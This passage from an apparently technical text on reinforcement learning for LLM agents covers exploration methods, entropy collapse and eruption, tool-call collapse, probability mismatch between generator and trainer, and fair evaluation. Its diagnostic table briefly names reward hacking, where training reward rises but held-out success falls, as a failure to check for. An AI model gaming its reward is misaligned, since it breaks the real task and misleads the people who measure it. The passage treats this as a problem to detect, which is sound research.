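Branches share their early tokens, and in effect those tokens receive the average advantage of all branches that contain them. If two branches have advantages of +1.2 and −0.8, the shared part gets +0.2 and each continuation gets its own value. Like GiGPO, ARPO compares actions taken from the same state, but it creates the repeated states by branching, while GiGPO uses states that happen to recur. Branching suits search agents better than software agents, because the trainer would have to copy a software agent's files at every branch.

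High entropy after a tool call may arise partly because a sentence can begin in many ways, so some branches may differ only in wording. Several high-entropy steps in a row can use up the branching budget on a single attempt. A successor, AEPO, spreads the budget more evenly between complete attempts and branches, and preserves updates from high-entropy tokens that ordinary clipping would discard.

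### Borrowing steps from another agent

An agent that branches still produces every alternative itself. *RAPO* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds steps from a different agent. Before training, this other agent attempts the same tasks, and a buffer stores the steps of its best attempts. During training, some attempts mix the two agents' work. At each step after the first in these attempts, the agent being trained has a 50% chance of writing the step itself. Otherwise, the algorithm retrieves the stored step whose history most resembles the current one and inserts its reasoning, tool call and result. The agent then continues from there. RL trains only on tokens the agent being trained wrote.

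A further score measures whether a retrieved step helped:

$$Z = \tanh\left(2\,\frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{before}}}\right) H_{\text{before}}$$

The score is 0.61 if entropy falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and −0.37 if it rises from 0.8 to 1.0. It is therefore higher for steps that begin with the agent uncertain and leave it more confident. The agent can be confident and wrong, so RAPO uses the score only to scale the advantage from the final answer. If the agent becomes confident and then fails, it receives a larger penalty.

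Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested all these methods on ten mathematics and question-answering datasets. The table gives average scores (%).

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.7 | 40.6 | 46.7 |
| DAPO (a GRPO variant with clip-higher) | 40.6 | 41.8 | 45.1 |
| GiGPO | 41.5 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| ARPO | 43.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| AEPO | 43.2 | 45.1 | 49.6 |
| RAPO | 47.0 | 47.6 | 51.3 |

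Branching raises GRPO's scores by 2 to 5 points, and AEPO is not consistently better than ARPO. The gaps are smaller on harder web-search tasks with the 7B model, where GRPO averages 15.1%, ARPO 15.3%, AEPO 15.9% and RAPO 17.0%.

RAPO's lead is hard to interpret because its stored steps came from a 14-billion-parameter agent already trained with RL using AEPO, so some of the gain may be a form of distillation. RAPO still beat GRPO when weaker models supplied the steps, and even when the algorithm inserted steps at random. The random test suggests that putting the agent in unfamiliar situations helps in itself, although random steps from a strong agent can also demonstrate good behavior.

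### Adjusting entropy by whole responses

AEM, the method of Zhao and colleagues that treats each response as one unit, changes the size of the updates and needs no extra attempts. It rests on a response-level version of the covariance result. For a natural-gradient step, which measures the size of an update by how much the policy's probabilities change, the change in entropy from a response $a$ is proportional to

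$$A(a, s)\left(S(a \mid s) - H(s)\right)$$

where $S(a \mid s) = -\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is how surprising the response was and $H(s)$ is the average surprise in that state. Reinforcing an unusually predictable response lowers entropy, and penalising one raises it.

AEM estimates surprise from the average token entropy of each response, rescales it to between 0 and 1 within the group, and gives more weight to confident responses. With a temperature setting of 1 and two responses at opposite ends of the scale, AEM multiplies the confident response's advantage by 1.46 and the uncertain one's by 0.54. Early in training most attempts fail, so the main effect is to penalise confident mistakes more heavily, which keeps entropy up. Later most attempts succeed, so the same rule reinforces confident successes and lets entropy fall, without a preset schedule.

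The table shows success rates (%) with and without AEM.

| Environment and model | Base method | Alone | With AEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | GRPO | 68.0 | 76.8 |
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | DAPO | 88.5 | 94.5 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | DAPO | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | GRPO | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | DAPO | 75.9 | 78.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 32B | DeepSWE | 42.3 | 43.7 |

AEM helps in every row and takes only 1.1% of training time. On SWE-bench Verified, adding it to a base method that already included clip-higher let the agent solve seven more of the 500 software problems. Replacing GRPO with DAPO improved the small ALFWorld agent by 20.5 points, compared with 8.8 for AEM. But DAPO was no better than GRPO with either Qwen model in the experiments of Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, so its benefit depends on the task.

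### Penalising repeated observations

None of these methods checks whether the agent reaches anything new. Dupty and colleagues add such a check to the reward. Their algorithm records the observations in each attempt and subtracts 1/40 of the success reward whenever one repeats. A bonus for new states could lead the agent to wander just to collect it, whereas the penalty only removes the benefit of standing still.

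In ALFWorld, an impossible command returns the message "Nothing happens." The agent gets no penalty the first time, because the message is new, but it gets one each time the message repeats, even if the command is different. The agent therefore learns to avoid impossible commands in general.

To isolate the effect, Dupty and colleagues trained two PPO agents with identical settings except for the penalty. The table shows results after 100 training steps.

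| Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success in familiar rooms | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success in new rooms | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps that repeat an observation* | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Different locations visited* | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Attempts that find the target object* | 76.6% | 87.5% |

(*In familiar rooms.)

This is direct evidence that wider coverage goes with higher success, and coverage rose before success did, but each setting was run only once, with a small model. After 300 steps, the agent with the penalty reached 94.0% success in ALFWorld, close to the results of turn-level PPO and SAPO with the same model.

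The method needs observations that repeat word for word. On a live website, a changing advertisement or a timestamp would make every page look new. In software work, the penalty could also discourage useful checks, because running the tests again after a failed repair may return exactly the same message.

### When falling entropy is a problem

An agent that has learned its task should be less uncertain. Once the data-science agent knows that its classifier needs `probability=True`, it gains nothing by leaving the option out in one attempt out of ten. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a method called GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the seven-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

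Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, therefore intervene only when entropy falls and the agent has stopped improving. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to research questions with text and images, using up to 75 turns. Their rule compares moving averages at training step $u$ with those from $w$ steps earlier:

$$\bar{H}_{u-w} - \bar{H}_u \ge \delta_H \quad \text{and} \quad |\bar{a}_u - \bar{a}_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

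Here $\bar{H}$ is average entropy, $\bar{a}$ is the average score for correct answers, and the trainer chooses the two thresholds $\delta$. With thresholds of 0.1 for entropy and 0.02 for the score, the condition holds if entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while the score moves from 0.50 to 0.51. If the score instead rises to 0.58, the agent is still learning and training continues. The score excludes bonuses and penalties for behaviour because they could hide a plateau.

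When the condition holds for several checks in a row, training returns to a checkpoint from before the fall and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate reduced from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Going back makes sense because a collapsed policy rarely samples the alternatives it would need to recover.

Tai and colleagues used the rule once, returning to step 20 of a run that ended at step 25. Entropy recovered, and validation scores rose above those of the original run. The two runs differed in both entropy bonus and learning rate, so comparing them can't show which change helped. The resumed run's final score of 42.3% also came from tests that allowed 75 turns. With a limit of 50 turns, the model scored 35.7%.

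Collecting the 512 attempts for one step took about 25 minutes on average after the first five steps, so a few wasted steps take hours. Tai and colleagues also limited early waste by allowing 25 turns per attempt at first, then 50, and finally 75. An agent that cannot yet search well gains little from a long attempt, because most of the extra turns come after it has gone wrong.

The rule can raise a false alarm when an agent has reached the best score it can get on its training tasks. An average over many tasks can also hide a collapse on the hard ones while the easy ones are still improving. Counting the different actions and observations in each group of attempts, separately for solved and unsolved tasks, would help to tell these cases apart. (Entropy can also rise out of control, which is a problem of training stability.)

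## How training becomes unstable, and what to watch

Entropy often falls simply because an agent has learned its task. A sudden, sharp rise is harder to explain that way, and some runs fail while entropy stays level. Trainers therefore track several numbers at every step: the average reward, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task, entropy, the KL divergence from the reference model, and the size of the gradient. Different failures produce different patterns in these numbers, and fixing one failure can cause another.

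### The echo trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 agents on a bandit problem, Sokoban, WebShop and Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent sometimes slips. On the bandit and Sokoban, both PPO and GRPO improved at first and then collapsed. PPO collapsed later there, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, probably because random slips make future rewards hard for PPO's critic to predict. Neither method collapsed on WebShop, where the agent earned high rewards from the start.

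In the bandit problem, each button is named after a profession, such as "teacher" or "engineer". Early in training, the agent reasoned in varied ways about which profession suggested a risky payout, but later it repeated one fixed phrasing. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. When a phrase happens to come before a success, training makes that phrase more likely, so it appears in more attempts and the next updates reinforce it again.

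The table shows the step at which each warning sign appeared. The reward figures come from PPO runs.

| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Sokoban | Falls near step 10 | Falls near step 10 | Step 110 |

A drop in the spread of rewards gave about 50 steps of warning on two tasks and none on the third. Such a drop is also ambiguous, because the spread is zero when every attempt succeeds, and on Frozen Lake it fell while performance was close to its best. Reading a few attempts from before and after the drop would show whether the agent is succeeding or failing. Gradient spikes come too late to serve as a warning, since Wang and colleagues found that runs rarely recovered after them.

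Their main remedy is to train only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited less. Removing the KL penalty and using clip-higher each lengthened the stable part of training. This is evidence against keeping the penalty for stability, but the experiments on simple tasks used a model with only half a billion parameters and ran for at most 200 steps. In *Scaling Up RL*, the penalty helped in much longer runs.

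The agents' reasoning also got shorter over 200 steps of training, falling from an average of 307 tokens to 90 on Sokoban and from 66 to 18 on the bandit. This is not always a problem. An agent trained to act without reasoning did about as well on Sokoban (20.7% against 21.5%), though it did worse on the bandit (81% against 100%). If reasoning doesn't affect the reward, training doesn't reinforce it.

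### Reasoning that ignores the task

An agent's reasoning can stay long and varied and still be useless. Suppose the data-science agent has a dozen ways of saying that it will inspect the columns and choose a robust classifier, and picks one at random regardless of what the table contains. Its reasoning has high entropy but doesn't depend on the task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*.

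Let $X$ be the input, meaning everything the agent has seen so far, and $Z$ the reasoning it writes next. The total entropy of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it.

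Suppose an agent faces two equally common tasks and uses four pieces of reasoning equally often. If it uses two pieces only for the first task and the other two only for the second, the total entropy is $\log 4 = 1.39$, made up of 0.69 of mutual information and 0.69 of conditional entropy, which is the entropy within each task. If it uses all four equally for both tasks, the total is still 1.39, but the mutual information is zero and the conditional entropy has doubled. A trainer who watched only the conditional entropy would think that exploration had improved.

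Nobody can compute the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it with a retrieval test. They take $P$ inputs with $G$ pieces of reasoning for each, and have the model compute how probable each piece would be after every one of the inputs. The test counts how often the true input gives the highest probability:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}\left[\,i = \arg\max_j \log p_\theta(Z_{i,k} \mid X_j)\right]$$

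Here $Z_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th piece of reasoning written for input $X_i$. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the input, accuracy falls to chance, which is $1/P$ for $P$ inputs, or 1.56% for 64. The test needs no second model and no extra attempts. In one set of training runs, accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while conditional entropy stayed high.

Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filters, an estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while measures of entropy had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The +0.39 correlation is moderate, and part of it may come from filtering, which raises both mutual information and success. On Sokoban, however, keeping only the best and worst attempts at each task raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20. The estimate is therefore more useful for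 finding out why a run has stalled than for choosing between two runs.

### Why low reward variance produces templates

The explanation in *RAGEN-2* compares two forces on the weights. For an input $x$, the gradient from the task reward satisfies

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

where $R$ is the reward of an attempt and $C$ is a constant. Suppose half the attempts at one task earn 1 and half earn 0, while attempts at another earn 0.70 or 0.72 equally often. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.01, so the limit is 50 times lower for the second task. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus push equally hard on both, and they take no account of whether the reasoning suits the task. On tasks with little variation in reward, these terms dominate the update.

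The measurements fit this account. When Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted tasks into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew with variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. They then trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the tasks, ranked by reward variance at every step. The agents trained on the two highest-variance quarters reached 21.1% and 19.5%, and the other two reached 10.7% and 11.0%. The bound does not hold for GRPO, which divides advantages by their standard deviation and so enlarges the updates from low-variance tasks.

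The remedy is again a filter, which ranks the tasks in a batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. If eight tasks have variances of 5.0, 4.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the first two make up 9.0 of the total 10, so the trainer drops the other six. The filter keeps more tasks when the variances are more even. The table gives peak success rates (%) for Qwen2.5-3B without and with the filter.

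| Algorithm | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

Nearly all the large gains are on Sokoban. Filtering did little for Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, even though the bound applies most directly to that method. Low variance is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Peak scores also don't show whether a run stayed stable afterwards.

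Filtering shortened each training step by 26% to 41% in Sokoban tests with a fixed number of attempts, because fewer attempts entered the update. But it can do harm when all tasks have similar variances, because it then discards useful data. Wang, Gui and colleagues suggest checking for this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the variances by their mean. The ratio was above 1 in two Sokoban settings where the filter helped, and 0.33 in a Frozen Lake setting where it lowered the result by five points. The filter also stopped helping on Frozen Lake when 80% or more of the movement was random, because high variance then reflected luck.

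### Entropy that surges and subsides

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, describe a failure that entropy does reveal. They trained four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with GRPO and GiGPO in ALFWorld and WebShop. Entropy fell at first, then surged, subsided and surged again. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did not prevent this in the ALFWorld runs.

In the first phase, the agent learns to write commands that the environment accepts. The share of valid actions rises quickly, and entropy falls because probability moves from many malformed commands to a smaller set of valid ones. Models already trained on agent demonstrations pass through this phase quickly or skip it.

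The second phase is the eruption. By now most attempts are valid and resemble each other, whether or not they succeed. When training changes the probability of one attempt, it also changes the probability of similar ones. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the log-probability of attempt $j$, $A_j$ its advantage and $\eta$ the learning rate. After a small update, the log-probability of attempt $i$ changes in proportion to

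$$\eta \sum_j A_j \langle g_i, g_j \rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_i, g_j \rangle$ is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions.

Suppose a group contains one good attempt with an advantage of +1 and one bad attempt with an advantage of −1. The good attempt's gradient has length 1, the bad one's has length 2, and their inner product is 1.5. The good attempt gains $1 \times 1 = 1$ from its own advantage but loses 1.5 from its similarity to the bad one, so its probability falls even though it succeeded. It would rise if the inner product were 0.2.

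The agent was most likely to produce valid attempts, so when these lose probability, the distribution flattens and entropy rises. This is the same covariance rule described in the account of exploration, but in the opposite direction. In the third phase, the flatter distribution produces more varied attempts, which interfere with each other less. Good attempts regain probability, entropy falls, and the attempts become similar again, so the cycle can restart.

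Li and colleagues found that bad attempts interfered with their group more strongly than good ones just before an eruption, and that this pattern weakened afterwards. They also found that the log-probability of valid attempts declined during training. The timing fits their account but doesn't prove that interference causes the surge.

During entropy eruptions, agents repeated more sentences and more often chose product options that did not appear on the web page. Some attempts with these faults still succeeded, so training reinforced the faults along with the good actions. The faults often persisted after entropy had fallen.

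### Separating good attempts from bad ones

SEAL (separation-enhanced agent learning) tries to reduce the interference at its source. During training, a small classifier reads the model's internal representation at each token and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. The classifier's error joins the usual loss with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAL}}$$

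Reducing this error moves the representations of good and bad attempts further apart. The trained agent doesn't need the classifier, so SEAL adds no computation when the agent is used. The table gives success rates (%). The ALFWorld figures are averages over six kinds of household task.

| Model | Base method | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with SEAL | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
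| Llama 3.2 1B | GRPO | 82.6 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GiGPO | 85.4 | 93.1 | 75.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 87.2 | 94.4 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GiGPO | 87.0 | 89.8 | 71.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GRPO | 91.1 | 95.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GiGPO | 92.3 | 95.0 | 71.9 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO | 81.0 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GiGPO | 89.6 | 90.7 | 75.0 | 79.7 |

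SEAL scores higher in all 16 comparisons. The largest gap is on WebShop, where a Llama agent trained with plain GRPO collapsed to zero reward after an eruption, while the same agent with SEAL reached 79.69%. That gap overstates the usual benefit, because GiGPO without SEAL scored 75.0% with the same model and task. Li and colleagues fixed the environment's random seed and don't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so it is unclear how often plain GRPO would collapse in this setting. The gains of 1 to 15 points in the other comparisons are better evidence of SEAL's benefit because they are consistent.

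One weakness of the method is that it gives every token in an attempt the same label. If a good and a bad attempt begin with the same words, the classifier receives identical inputs with opposite labels, so it cannot tell the attempts apart until their words differ.

### Tool calls that fall apart

Tool-calling agents write special control tokens to mark where a call begins and ends and where a turn stops. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, found that RL can raise the probability of these tokens until they crowd out all other tokens. They trained two small models with GRPO on 300 multi-turn tasks from the tool-use benchmark BFCL-V3.

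The Qwen2.5-1.5B agent at first kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Later, stray pieces of tool-call markup appeared in its replies. Eventually it wrote little more than a marker that opens a call, followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn. Reward dropped suddenly, and the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply and stayed high.

The collapsed agent could still use tools, but not in the format it had trained with. Hao and colleagues tested it on another benchmark, ACEBench. It scored 0% in its training format, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model, and 24.75% in ACEBench's own format, close to the untrained model's 26%. Testing a collapsed model in a second format is therefore a quick way to tell whether it has lost the skill or only the ability to use its training format.

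Hao and colleagues then tried several ways of adding correct examples to RL. The table gives average success (%) on BFCL-V3.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 12.50 |
| GRPO | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| SFT | 16.75 | 20.00 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.00 |
| GRPO with correct attempts added to each group | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| GRPO with hints during the attempts | 0.00 | 0.75 |
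| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20.00 | 23.25 |
| The same, plus SFT on written reflections | 25.75 | 19.50 |

SFT alone clearly improved both models over their starting scores. Of the methods that include RL, only the two that alternate it with SFT clearly improved both. After each phase of RL, these two methods fine-tune the agent on correct solutions to the tasks it had failed on every attempt. Adding correct attempts or hints during RL worked badly, probably because the policy would rarely have produced such text on its own, which made the updates large and erratic. With a single round of SFT before RL, Qwen3-1.7B did better for a while than it did with plain GRPO, but then collapsed.

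Even with this remedy, the models did poorly in ACEBench's own format. The two alternating versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 8.75% and 12%, well below the untrained model, and SFT alone scored zero. Like the Sokoban agents of Lin and colleagues, these models had come to depend on one way of writing commands. Varying the format in the SFT examples might help, but Hao and colleagues did not test this. Their results also come from very small models and few training tasks, so larger agents may behave differently.

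### When two programs disagree about the same model

The software used for training can also cause instability. Most training systems use one program to generate attempts quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they may round numbers differently or store them at different precision, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

The policy gradient assumes that the attempts come from the policy in training. If another distribution generated them, each token needs an importance ratio to correct for the difference:

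$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y \mid s)}$$

Here $y$ is a token, $s$ is the text before it, and the two policies are the model as computed by the generator and by the trainer. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the trainer gives it 0.3, the token appears in the data less often than it would under the trainer's probability, so each appearance gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

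Verma measured how much the two programs' token probabilities can differ when the generator uses compressed numbers to save memory, and set a limit of 0.05 on the KL divergence per token. Storing the model's weights and internal signals in 8 bits gave 0.0055, well below the limit. Storing its memory of earlier tokens in an 8-bit format gave 7.61, and about 40% of tokens differed. Compressing the weights to 4 bits gave 6.86. Neither of the two settings that exceeded the limit was any faster. Their divergences are so large that they may reflect faults in particular software versions as well as ordinary rounding.

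In one test with 4-bit weights, a single token had a ratio of about 825. A token like this can ruin an update. If a batch has 99 tokens with a ratio of 1 and one with 825, the effective number of samples is

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{924^2}{99 + 825^2} \approx 1.25$$

so the update depends almost entirely on one token. PPO's clipping offers only partial protection. It cancels this token's effect if the advantage is positive, but if the advantage is negative, the token's gradient is 825 times its normal size.

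Truncation replaces $w$ with $\min(w, c)$. With a limit of $c = 2$, the effective number of samples in the example rises to 99. Underweighting a token biases the update slightly, but a small bias usually does less harm than a huge random step.

The mismatch is detectable before any learning happens, because every ratio should be close to 1 just after the two programs load the same weights. This check works only with the probabilities that the generator recorded. Many training programs recompute the old probabilities themselves, which makes the ratios equal 1 however much the two programs' probabilities differ.

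### Attempts from an outdated policy

Long attempts create a second gap between the two policies. In synchronous training, the trainer waits for every attempt in a batch to finish, so one slow software build can leave the other machines idle. Asynchronous training lets the generator continue while the trainer updates the weights. Some attempts then come from a policy that is several updates old, and a long attempt may begin under one version of the weights and end under another.

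Wang and colleagues tested a simpler form of staleness by using each batch of attempts for 1, 5 or 10 updates. Agents that got fresh attempts for every update learned faster and did better on new tasks. The experiment used small models and simple games, and reusing a batch differs from asynchronous generation, where the attempts in a batch differ in age. But both hurt training because more tokens' ratios leave the clipping range as the policy changes, and those tokens either stop contributing to the update or get the wrong weight.

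Staleness and software mismatch both spread the ratios out, but you can tell them apart by the age of the data. The effect of a mismatch appears even in the newest attempts, while the effect of staleness grows with the number of updates since the attempt. The direct remedy for staleness is to set an age limit, so that the trainer discards any older attempt. A strict limit wastes slow attempts, which are often attempts at the hardest tasks.

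### Mixture-of-experts models and GSPO

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A tiny change in the router's input can send a token to a different expert, and the token's probability may then jump. Token-level ratios are therefore less reliable than in an ordinary model.

Verma examined this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. When the generator ran with 4-bit weights, the router's top-ranked expert changed for 31% of tokens, and at least one of the eight experts changed for 87%. The router was not compressed, so the changes came from small errors in its inputs. In a test on the same kind of model, 18.6% of the ratios fell outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 before any training.

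Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole sequence:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \rho_j\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in sequence $\tau$, and $\rho_j$ is the ratio for token $j$. Random jumps in opposite directions cancel out, so if one token doubles in probability and another halves, the two together leave $s$ at 1. A single token with a ratio of 825 among 999 unchanged tokens gives $s = e^{6.72/1000} \approx 1.007$, so no token's gradient grows by more than 0.7%.

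Averaging also makes $s$ barely move in normal training, so GSPO needs a much narrower clipping range. Verma recommends about 0.0003 instead of GRPO's 0.2, and reports that the GRPO setting made a GSPO run fail at its first step. The 1.007 in the last example is well outside the narrow range, so if the attempt had a positive advantage, clipping would remove all 1,000 tokens from the update because of one odd token. For an agent, the trainer must also choose whether a sequence means one turn or the whole trajectory. Over a whole trajectory, a large change in one short command could have almost no effect on the average.

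Verma's runs provide limited evidence in favor of GSPO. On the mixture-of-experts model, GSPO reached about four times the accuracy of plain GRPO. But in another run on a mixture-of-experts model, plain GRPO ran for 50 steps without collapsing and reached 41.3% on validation problems. Verma therefore calls GSPO the safer default but does not claim that GRPO always fails.

### One search agent through five runs

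Verma's search agent, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, is a useful case because the book also describes the remedies that failed. It is one author's account of small-budget runs, so it illustrates how a diagnosis can develop but cannot establish how often each remedy works.

In the first run, with no entropy control, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The attempts in each group became alike and earned similar rewards, so the advantages shrank and learning stalled. The run did not crash, and the reward curve alone could have been mistaken for an ordinary plateau.

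The second run added an entropy bonus as the obvious remedy, but the bonus was too large, so entropy exploded and the agent wrote incoherent text. A smaller bonus in the third run also failed to keep entropy steady. Verma argues that a fixed bonus opposes a pressure that changes during training, so a setting that balances it at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400. EPO's range around the historical average, described earlier, is one way to let the correction vary.

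The fourth run replaced the bonus with clip-higher, which only delayed the collapse. A short test would have ended before the failure and made clip-higher look sufficient. In the fifth run, the Clip-Cov run described earlier, entropy stayed in a moderate range. But the book also lists the correctness-gated reward as part of this run, so we can't be certain that Clip-Cov caused the improvement. The book's accuracy figures for the run also disagree with each other, so the entropy record is firmer evidence.

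A second series of runs, with a 14-billion-parameter agent that repaired software, went similarly. In the first run, entropy dropped from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the agent's outputs shrank to about four tokens. Clip-Cov and a KL penalty kept the next run from collapsing. A later run with a constant learning rate collapsed around step 20. The last run, which lowered the learning rate over time among other changes, stayed stable for 146 steps, but the agent did not learn to fix more bugs. Verma concluded that the tasks were too hard for the model, a problem that stability adjustments cannot fix.

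### From symptom to remedy

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the test in the third column should come before the remedy.

| What the trainer sees | Likely cause | Test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards within groups become alike while success is still low | Echo trap | Compare the wording of early and recent attempts | Train on tasks with varied rewards; try clip-higher |
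| Success stalls while entropy stays level | Template collapse | Run the retrieval test and compare it with chance | Filter by reward variance if the variances differ widely |
| Entropy falls steadily and success stops rising | Entropy collapse | Count different actions on unsolved tasks | Return to an earlier checkpoint; try Clip-Cov |
| Entropy surges after most actions have become valid | Interference between similar attempts | Track the log-probability of valid attempts and the share of repeated sentences | Return to an earlier checkpoint; try SEAL |
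| Entropy climbs soon after the trainer adds an entropy bonus | A bonus that is too large | Repeat a short run without it | Remove the bonus or control entropy at selected tokens |
| Tool calls become malformed and KL divergence jumps | Control tokens crowd out other text | Try the same checkpoint with another call format | Alternate RL with SFT on failed tasks, then test new formats |
| Ratios differ from 1 before the first update | The generator and trainer compute different probabilities | Score the same tokens with both programs | Use higher precision for generation; truncate the ratios |
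| Ratios spread out as attempts get older | Stale data | Plot the ratios against the age of the attempts | Limit the age of attempts and the updates per batch |
| A mixture-of-experts model has a few extreme ratios | Tokens switch between experts | Compare the router's choices in both programs | Use GSPO with its own clipping range |
| Most groups produce no update | Tasks that are too easy or too hard | Count groups in which all rewards are equal | Change the mix of tasks |
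| Training reward rises but held-out success falls | Reward hacking, or prompts that differ between training and testing | Read high-reward attempts and compare the exact prompts | Repair the reward or the prompt format |

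## Testing whether reinforcement learning helped

To find out whether RL was worth doing, a developer has to compare the trained agent fairly with alternatives. A stable training run with a rising reward doesn't settle the question, because a better prompt might have achieved as much, or the agent might now do in one attempt what it could already do in three.

### A fair comparison

Every version of the agent should start from the same base model and use the same tools, harness and interaction budget. The budget alone can change a score considerably, as it did for Tai and colleagues' research agent.

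RL should then compete with three baselines.

| Baseline | Explanation it rules out if RL does better |
|---|---|
| The base model with a prompt from automatic search, such as GEPA | Better instructions would have been enough |
| SFT on the same tasks | Any training on these tasks would have worked as well |
| Several attempts by the base model | RL only saves attempts |

Suppose the untrained data-science agent writes a good enough classifier in 30% of attempts and the RL agent in 60%. With three attempts, the untrained agent succeeds at least once $1 - 0.7^3 = 66\%$ of the time. But repeated sampling can substitute for RL only if a program can pick out the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm.

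A fair comparison also requires good sampling settings for the base model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) sampled from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, which favours whole responses that already have high probability under the model. On single-response reasoning, this matched a model trained with RL. The gain may not be dependable, because when Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution directly in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, the improvements were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks.

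### New tasks and changed environments

The test tasks must be new, and some should come from environments the agent has never seen. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* trained each Qwen2.5 agent in one of five environments and tested it in all five. In the training environment, the average gain was 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model. In the other four, the average gains were 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively.

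Some agents got worse at tasks they weren't trained on. After a 7B agent was trained in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, its score on the shopping site WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the agent had apparently come to rely on the list. Training on several environments helps, but transfer can still be small. *AgentRL* (2025) trained a 32B agent on five tasks together, which raised its overall score on an unfamiliar tool-use benchmark from 59.9 to 61.4.

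Small changes to a familiar environment, such as renamed tools, reworded error messages or a missing hint, are also worth testing. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed users' queries, the tools, the observations and the subject area. They found that agents trained with SFT and agents trained with RL both performed worse, to varying degrees.

### Repeated runs and the full cost

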